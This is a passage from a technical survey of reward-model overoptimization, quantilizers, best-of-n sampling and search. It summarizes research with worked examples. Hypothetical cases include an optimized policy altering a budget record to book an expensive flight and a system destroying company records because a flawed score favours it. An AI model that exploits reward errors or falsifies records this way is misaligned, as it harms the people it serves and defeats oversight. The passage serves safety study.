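The same limit appears when an agent can't observe everything that matters, such as what a user intends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an agent that uses a learned dynamics model to infer the hidden state. The paper bounds the error in the learned reward by three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks with the square root of that number. The second comes from the inexact model, and the third from regularization that keeps the calculation stable. Extra comparisons do not directly reduce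 the second or third.

Their result requires the past's influence on the world to fade quickly enough that errors in the inferred state don't build up. It also assumes that the reward is linear and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule. It covers only learning the reward, so any damage a planner might do with that reward is additional.

### Why low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a low average error on such data guarantees low regret after optimization. Regret here is measured for a whole policy instead of a clip.

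For a fixed data distribution that gives every action in every state some probability, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, however low, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. This happens when a bad policy's behaviour is very rare in the data, because the reward model can then badly overrate that behaviour with little effect on its average error.

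Suppose a harmful action makes up one in 10,000 examples. Its true reward is −10, its learned reward is +10, and every other score is correct. The average error is only 0.002, but if no other action scores above 5, a policy trained on the learned reward will always take the harmful one. A test based on average error would need a threshold below 0.002 to rule this out, and the threshold would have to be lower still if the rarest action were rarer. In a large problem, it may be impossible to reach.

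Regularization changes how large an error has to be, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when training penalizes distance from a reference policy. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^(R̂(a)/β)

A reference policy might give a certain bad reply one time in a million. Suppose the learned reward overrates that reply at 2 and scores every other reply 0. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the bad reply 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so only about 2% of the time. The stronger penalty works here, but it would hold back an equally rare reply that deserved a 2 by just as much, because the penalty depends on how unusual a reply is and not on whether its score is wrong.

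### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

A dynamics model can also be accurate on average and still rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the real world. The paper proves that if the available policies include a continuous range of action probabilities, any learned model whose ranking differs at all from the true one will reverse at least one pair. The only exception is a model that rates every policy as equally good. The result still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

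This is a weaker statement than it may sound. A reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and a planner may never choose between those two policies. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. A large reversal is one in which the real world favours one policy by more than ε and the learned model favours the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, none can occur as long as

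1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9. On the right, δ is the largest error in the model's probability for any outcome of any action. Suppose designers can tolerate reversals of up to 1 point, the most that a single step can earn. If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 1 percentage point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires an error a hundred times smaller. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and its guarantee depends on δ, which developers of a large system rarely know.

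At γ = 0, errors in the dynamics model don't affect the ranking, so a greedy system can't exploit them. But a far-sighted judgment still depends on the overseer's own predictions.

### When uncertainty should count for a plan and when against it

Developers can estimate where a learned model is unreliable by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. They can then add the disagreement to a plan's score as a bonus or subtract it as a penalty.

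Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and plan B has an estimated value of 9 with an uncertainty of 4. Adding the uncertainty as a bonus gives scores of 11 and 13, so the system tries B. Subtracting it as a penalty gives 9 and 5, so the system stays with A. If B is really worth 5, trying it yields 5 points less than A's estimated value. During training, trying B is still useful because the system observes what B leads to, people can compare the result with other clips, and the error shrinks. After deployment, there may be nobody to correct the mistake, and the system could repeat it indefinitely.

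UBP2 uses the bonus to learn faster. It scores each imagined sequence of H steps by

Σ γᵗ (r + λ₁σ_r + λ₂σ_d) + γᴴ (q + λ₃σ_q)

where r is the predicted reward for a step and q is the estimated value after the last one. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the later value, and the λ terms set the size of each bonus. UBP2 also asks for comparisons of clips that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty.

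Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or using a hammer. They averaged the success rate over all of training, which favours fast learning. UBP2 scored 76.1%, while the same kind of planner without bonuses or optimistic queries scored 62.6%. Two methods that learned without a dynamics model scored 60.8% and 61.6%. The advantage was largest on some of the hard tasks. On "sweep into", for example, UBP2 scored 36.4% and the planner without bonuses scored 1.1%.

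Removing one part at a time suggests that the bonus for uncertain rewards contributed little to the gain. The average fell only slightly without it, to 75.5%, but dropped to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain dynamics and to 69.3% without the optimistic choice of queries. These tests used five runs per task, and results varied widely between runs. In three tasks, looking 11 steps ahead worked better than 7, so a longer horizon helped while the robot could still correct its models.

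The comparisons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. The results therefore show how well the planner explores, but not how well it performs with the generous or shifting ratings that people give. UBP2 plans with bonuses only until its comparison budget runs out, after which a learned policy takes over.

For deployment, researchers have mostly used penalties. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two such methods: MOPO, which lowers a plan's predicted return where its networks disagree, and MOReL, which ends a simulated run when the disagreement passes a threshold. Both keep the system close to situations it has data on, which also stops it from finding better plans elsewhere. Checking for disagreement can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

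Sim-OPRL combines the two approaches. It looks for simulated clips whose reward is uncertain, but penalizes uncertain dynamics when generating them, because asking people about events that may be impossible is of little use. It penalizes both kinds of uncertainty when optimizing the final policy. In a small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the penalties from the final policy, and also when they removed the dynamics penalty from the simulated clips.

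Even during training, a bonus can be a bad idea if the trial is dangerous. A hospital can't give patients doubtful treatments to improve a model, but it can ask doctors to compare imagined ones.

### Using preferences to repair the model

Asking people about imagined clips creates a new problem if the clips show impossible events. Someone comparing the maze agent's shortcut through the wall with the walk round it may prefer the shortcut because it finishes sooner. The reward network then learns to favour the impossible route, so the feedback reinforces the exploitation it was supposed to correct.

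RENEW avoids this by instead asking people which clip is more physically realistic and training the dynamics model on their answers. It keeps the Bradley–Terry rule but scores each clip by the log probability that the dynamics model gives to its events. When a person judges the walk round the wall more realistic, training makes that walk more probable in the model and the shortcut less probable. The person only needs to know that walls are solid, not how to solve the maze.

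Building a dynamics model from nothing this way takes many comparisons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. They trained models of mazes on 500 transitions per network, then used 1,600 comparisons on each maze, concentrating on places where the networks disagreed. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of correctly predicted moves rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons came from all over the maze. In 20-by-20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

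Concentrating comparisons on uncertain states also preserved what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, spreading comparisons evenly over the starting states made the model's predictions worse, while RENEW improved them.

A program with access to the true dynamics answered every question, so the experiments don't show how reliably people would spot the errors. The researchers also measured prediction accuracy but not how well a planner performed with the repaired model. At 94.9% accuracy, if the errors were spread at random, a 20-step route would be free of them about 35% of the time. A planner looking for shortcuts would do worse, because a wall missing from the model makes a route look shorter.

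## Imitation, quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A planner searches every route its model allows, including routes that no person would try. Developers can instead restrict a system to actions that people might take. They first train an imitator, a policy that copies human demonstrations, and then use a learned score to choose among its outputs. A language model trained on human writing is one such imitator.

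These methods differ in how much the score affects the choice. A system that takes a single sample from the imitator ignores the score. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of what the imitator might do. Best-of-n sampling keeps the top-scored of n outputs, so it is the same as imitation at n = 1 and, as n grows, approaches greedy choice over everything the imitator could produce. Stronger selection makes better use of an accurate score, but it also gives the score's errors more influence over behaviour.

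### Imitation and compounding error

A pure imitator can't exploit a learned score, because it doesn't use one. Its weakness is compounding error, in which small copying mistakes can lead to larger ones. Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who stays near the middle of the lane. If the system drifts toward the edge, it enters a situation the recordings hardly cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

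*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator would meet, its expected loss over T steps can grow as fast as εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. Suppose ε is 0.001 and every step from the first mistake onward costs 1 point. The expected loss is about 5 points over 100 steps and about 370 over 1,000. If the imitator recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected loss would be only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 1 point over 1,000.

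One remedy is to let the imitator act and then ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached. The training data then show how to recover, but the demonstrator has to stay available during training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can do better than the T² formula implies. The formula holds ε fixed as tasks get longer. But a demonstration with ten times as many steps also contains ten times as many examples of the demonstrator's decisions, so an imitator that applies one rule at every step can learn that rule more accurately. If training maximizes the probability that the imitator assigns to the complete demonstrations, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss need not grow with the horizon. This result requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range, that the network be able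 to represent the demonstrator's policy, and that the set of policies it can represent not be too complex. If each step adds its own reward, so that the possible total grows with T, the loss can still grow, but in proportion to T rather than T².

If a harmful mistake happens to score well, a planner becomes more likely to make it, but an imitator does not. However, an imitator also isn't trained to do better than the people it copies, so it would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

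### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer picks a fraction q, and the system ranks the actions of an imitator, which copies people, by score and chooses at random from the top q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, chooses from the top 10%. At q = 1 the system behaves exactly like the imitator, and as q approaches zero it chooses the highest-scoring action the imitator might take.

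The main attraction is a bound on harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the imitator takes action a. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

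Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the imitator's. Suppose the imitator destroys a company's records once in 100,000 decisions, and each time does 10,000 points of harm. Its expected harm is 0.1 points per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1 point, and reaches 1 point only if every record-destroying action falls in the top 10%. The limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 10 points. A maximizer does 10,000 points of harm at every decision if destroying the records has the highest score.

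The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why the score overrates them. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep harm this low.

A smaller q raises both the score and the possible harm, so the best guarantee usually lies somewhere in between. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, expresses this as a lower limit on true performance:

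true performance ≥ average score of the chosen actions − k/q

Here k is an upper bound on the imitator's average loss from effects the score leaves out. Suppose k is 0.1, and the average score is 5 for the imitator, 8 for its top 10% and 9 for its top 1%. The guarantees are then 4.9, 7 and −1, so the designer should prefer the top 10% (q = 0.1).

This formula assumes that the score never underrates an action. Carey shows that the guarantee weakens if hidden benefits are possible, and disappears if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited. Suppose 1% of the imitator's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 100. The imitator's hidden effects average zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer loses 10 points on average if all of the harmful actions and none of the beneficial ones fall in the top 10%.

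### Quantilizing one step or a whole plan

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the factor of 1/q multiplies across steps. A system that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each of six steps can make a particular six-step sequence up to a million times more likely than it was under the imitator. Quantilizing complete six-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the imitator has to produce whole plans and the score has to rank them.

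*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantilizing agent that first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, goes there and stays. If 100 states pass and one of them has a falsely high reward, the agent ends up in that state 1% of the time, while a maximizer always goes there if the false reward is the highest. The paper proves that the agent's average regret is close to zero when only a small fraction of states have corrupt rewards.

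Carey tested quantilizers on whole episodes in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In a version of mountain car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the goal. In "Hopper", it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to keep moving without falling. In a pinball game, players could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the misleading score and trained a network to copy only the best-scoring ones.

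In all three tasks, reinforcement learning got high scores but poor true performance, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One possible reason is a shortage of data. The top 1% amounts to about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in mountain car and 4 in pinball, so stricter selection left much less to copy. The theory assumes a perfect quantilizer, so it doesn't account for this loss of data.

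### What a learned imitator can't rule out

The 1/q bound compares a quantilizer with the imitator, which may differ from the person it copies. If the person would never take an action, a perfect imitator gives it probability zero, so selecting among the imitator's samples can't produce it. A learned imitator is trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.

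*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) develops this objection for systems that maximize reward while a KL penalty holds them close to an imitator. The imitator is Bayesian, so it predicts by taking a weighted average over many hypotheses about the demonstrator. An optimizer can exploit any strange hypothesis that the imitator can't confidently rule out.

Suppose the imitator gives a weight of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that, in some unfamiliar situation, the demonstrator would do whatever maximizes the learned reward. A policy that behaves this way has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even over a million steps. After the first few steps, the imitator's predictions shift toward this hypothesis because it explains the actions so far, so further steps of the same kind add almost nothing to the KL penalty.

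The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a substantial probability only if every plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator does. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help the rest of the time. The paper describes the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". With suitable settings, staying close to this imitator restrains the system at least as much as staying close to the demonstrator would. However, there may be no useful policy close enough to the pessimistic imitator, and the system may keep needing human help.

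### How far best-of-n moves from the imitator

Developers of language models use best-of-n far more than explicit quantilizers, and it limits selection in a similar way. Imagine ranking everything the imitator could produce by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples lands at rank u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the KL divergence from the imitator:

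KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The number of samples needed grows quickly, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. The formula is exact if no two outputs tie and gives an upper bound otherwise.

The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the imitator. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, the imitator in the travel example alters the budget record and then books the expensive flight. The learned reward ranks this plan highest, so best-of-n chooses it whenever it is sampled. That happens 1.6% of the time at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

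A limit on KL divergence alone is a much weaker constraint than best-of-n. With the same 1.84 nats that best-of-16 uses, a trained policy could choose the dishonest plan 36% of the time. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can use the whole limit on one exploit. Best-of-n also selects only among finished outputs, unlike methods that search over partial answers, so it finds a multi-step exploit only if the imitator already produces all the steps in one output.

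*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how selection can first help and then harm. A model produces two ordinary replies 49% of the time each and a flawed reply 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores rank the two common replies correctly and overrate only the rare one. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following results:

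| Samples | Chance of choosing the flawed reply | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

With 19 or more samples, the average is lower than with one. A quantilizer that picks from the top half (q = 0.5) chooses the best reply 96% of the time and the flawed one 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88. Drawing more samples doesn't change this. But a badly chosen q gives no protection, since at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always picks the flawed reply.

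### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

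They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and found that the gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The α term describes how quickly true quality rises at first, and the β term describes the loss from overoptimization. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. In a case like this, the compute required would stop most developers well before true quality fell below that of a single sample.

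Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed the amount of overoptimization, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

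In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and later to lower it. This doesn't make reinforcement learning gentler, because a policy can move away from its starting point in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the learned score. When they plotted the gold score against the learned score, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

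The experiment treated each reply as one action, so it compared two ways of optimizing a single choice and didn't test planning over many steps. It also left out the mistakes people make when comparing replies, because the gold model was right by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train without a separate reward model.

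Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more true gain and risks overoptimization. More data justifies more selection, but only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, doubling what 1,000 comparisons can achieve would take a trillion.

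The researchers tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that test barely distinguishes the two, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

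### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Noise in the scores doesn't by itself explain why true quality falls. If the learned score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, replies with higher scores always have higher true value on average. When the noise varies as much as the true values do, each extra point of learned score adds an average of half a point of true value. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

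Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error, which is occasionally enormous. Suppose good replies are worth 2 and bad replies 0, both are equally common, and a reply gets a score of 6. A good reply needs an error of 4 to reach that score, and a bad one needs an error of 6. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is about 22,000 times as likely as an error of 6, so the reply is almost certainly good. If the probability density of an error x falls off only as 1/x³, an error of 4 is only about 3.4 times as likely. At a score of 100, the required errors are 98 and 100, which are almost equally likely under this heavy-tailed distribution, so the score no longer shows whether the reply is good.

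*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated this by adding random errors to random true values and choosing the best of up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the chosen sample kept rising as the number of samples grew. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, it never rose significantly above the average of zero.

A KL penalty can fail to prevent this problem. Suppose a worthless reply has a mistaken score of 1 million and appears once in a million samples. Raising its frequency to once in 1,000 samples makes the policy no better, but it increases the average learned reward by about 1,000 points and the KL divergence by only 0.006 nats.

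Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* how the expected true value of the chosen reply changes as n grows, assuming true values are bounded and errors are independent of them. With normal errors, it approaches the best possible value. With Laplace errors, whose tail is somewhat heavier, it levels off below that. With even heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average of a random sample. Even normal errors can lead best-of-n to choose bad replies if the errors vary most among those replies, because they then get most of the extreme scores. In one simulation of this kind, best-of-n did worse than random choice.

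A decline may not show until n is large. If the top 0.1% of scores are unreliable, they affect about 1% of choices at n = 10 but 63% at n = 1,000. Average accuracy is again little help in detecting this problem, so Gui and colleagues propose tail calibration, which checks whether the top-scoring replies are better than average.

They applied this check to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of replies was at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. Eurus-RM-7B gave its best results at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three other reward models made results worse as soon as n exceeded 1, including Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points.

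Gui and colleagues then used half the data to set a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised correctness over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points across the six bad ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as tail calibration did. These results suggest that serious failures at moderate n are uncommon and that developers can often detect them if they have correct answers to check against. They don't show what happens beyond 32 samples.

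### Whether best-of-n is good enough

Researchers disagree about whether choosing n carefully is enough, partly because they measure success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured expected true reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and assumed that the reward model has a small average squared error on typical replies. Sriraman and Block (2026) explain in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the earlier work proved best-of-n is not optimal in this setting. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, however, in the special case where replies are simply right or wrong.

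Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic method that penalizes replies in proportion to how far selection has raised their probability. It uses the chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in probability relative to the reference policy:

χ² = Σ π_ref(a) · (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)²

Raising the probability of the dishonest travel plan from 0.1% to 36% produces a KL divergence of only 1.84 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 129. A chi-squared penalty is therefore large for a policy that concentrates on one rare exploit. Under the assumptions of the analysis, this method's performance doesn't decline as the number of samples grows.

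Sriraman and Block instead measured success by win rate, how often a judge prefers the chosen reply to one from the reference policy. They assumed that the learned and true scores rarely rank two typical replies differently. Under this assumption, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only draw and score samples. Their bound on its loss has one term that grows with n, because more samples give more chances to exploit the reward model's errors, and another that shrinks with n, because more samples are more likely to include a good reply.

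The two conclusions are compatible because win rate ignores the size of a loss. Suppose a system wins 99 comparisons by 1 point each and loses one by 1,000 points. Its win rate is 99%, but its average result is about −9 points. Win rate is therefore a poor measure of safety where one rare action can do great harm, even though it is a reasonable measure of which chatbot people prefer. Showing that best-of-n is optimal for win rate is little evidence that it avoids such harm.

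Best-of-n can still overoptimize under the win-rate measure if n is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws N replies and picks at random from the top 1/M of them. This makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 16, it picks from the top 10 of 160 replies or the top 100 of 1,600, so drawing more replies doesn't increase the selection pressure. Developers still have to choose M, but the bound for this variant doesn't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where this property isn't needed.

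### Caution toward unusual replies

Giving higher-scoring candidates a higher chance of selection, instead of always taking the top one, doesn't always reduce reward hacking much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this rule with 75 candidates on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Reward hacking fell only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error.

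Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of replies that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network predicts well for replies like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a warning that the reward model may be unreliable. Each reply then gets an adjusted score:

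adjusted score = learned score − λ · prediction error

The system still takes the reply with the highest adjusted score. Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual replies alike, including good ones.

They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and on a set of varied reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. They trained the small network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

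| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward model with caution, n = 512 | Caution alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, adding caution gave a better result at 512 samples than the reward model alone achieved at any n. On the other two tests, it prevented only part of the decline.

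The method in the last column uses no reward score and picks the reply that looks most typical. It nearly matched the combined method on GSM8K and beat it on the other two tests, so much of the benefit at 512 samples came from returning to the imitator's ordinary behaviour. On BIG-Bench Hard, using this reward model halved the number of correct answers.

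## What search adds to a good judge of single moves

Tree search compares partial outputs as well as complete ones, whereas best-of-n compares only complete outputs. Researchers need tasks with an exact reward to measure what a greedy system loses by not searching. Board games have an exact reward because the rules determine who has won. In language tasks, the system usually has to rely on a learned score, and the same kinds of search have often added little.

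### How tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero uses it, needs a policy to propose moves and a value estimate to score positions. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average for every move on the path. After a set number of simulations, the system usually plays the move it has examined most.

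On the way down, a typical rule picks the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far for the move, and P is the probability that the policy gives it. N counts all simulations that have passed through the position, n counts those that took this move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the policy gives move A 80% and move B 20%. After ten simulations, eight have tried A, with an average value of 0.5, and two have tried B, with an average of 0.7. The formula gives A 0.78 and B 0.91, so the next simulation tries B. The policy determines which moves the search tries first, but a move with better results can then outscore one the policy prefers.

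Developers can train the policy to match these results. If 60 of 100 simulations go through B, training moves the policy's probability for B from 20% toward 60%. The better policy then guides the next search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop in MuZero, which searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. Training the policy this way is a form of planning in advance, since the resulting policy can act without search.

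### Chess with and without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a chess network plays if it always picks the move with the best score. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these scores. The network acts greedily on learned judgments, but it learned them from an engine instead of a human overseer.

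The researchers then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of systems. The opponents included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas, each with and without search. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

| System | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
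|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. At those gaps, the version with search should score 93% or 94% against the value network alone. The new network, which was trained on a chess engine's scores, finished 412 points below that engine. It nearly matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles but finished 171 points behind it in the tournament, so puzzle results understate how much search helps over a whole game.

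The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The greedy network could fail to finish games it was winning. If one move forces checkmate in three moves and another in five, both have a win probability of 100%, so the network's scores don't favor the faster one. It might keep switching between winning plans and eventually draw. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would give the faster mate a higher value, 0.970 compared with 0.951. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so their system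 did use some search to finish games.

The researchers also compared learning to judge moves with learning to imitate them, using a smaller network of 9 million parameters. The network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained to score every legal move and 65.7% when trained only to copy Stockfish's choice. Much of this gap probably comes from the amount of data, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves to score but only one to copy. A further test with equal amounts of data largely supported that explanation.

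### How much each extra simulation is worth

Schultz and colleagues trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on game records alone. It tracks the board, lists the legal moves and scores them, and in chess it does each with more than 99% accuracy. The search could therefore use the model's own predictions, without a chess program to apply the rules.

Without search, the model's estimated chess rating was 2923. It rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3088 with 250 and 3209 with 2,000. Between 250 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 40 points. The researchers estimated these ratings from games against Stockfish at various strengths and anchored them to a rating list for fast chess, although the searching model was too slow to play at that speed. On their scale, Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated 2926, far above its 2299 in the earlier tournament, so rating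 differences are informative mainly within a single study.

In a second design, the model learned from search trees written as text, up to three moves deep. It could then write a search and choose a move in a single pass, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position, its first scores favoured a losing idea, but the written search found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, taken from a computer chess list on 19 April 2026.

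However, search can't correct an evaluation that is wrong in the same way throughout the tree. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game +7 in its own favour. The game was a draw, even though Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score that high normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

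### Search during training and search afterwards

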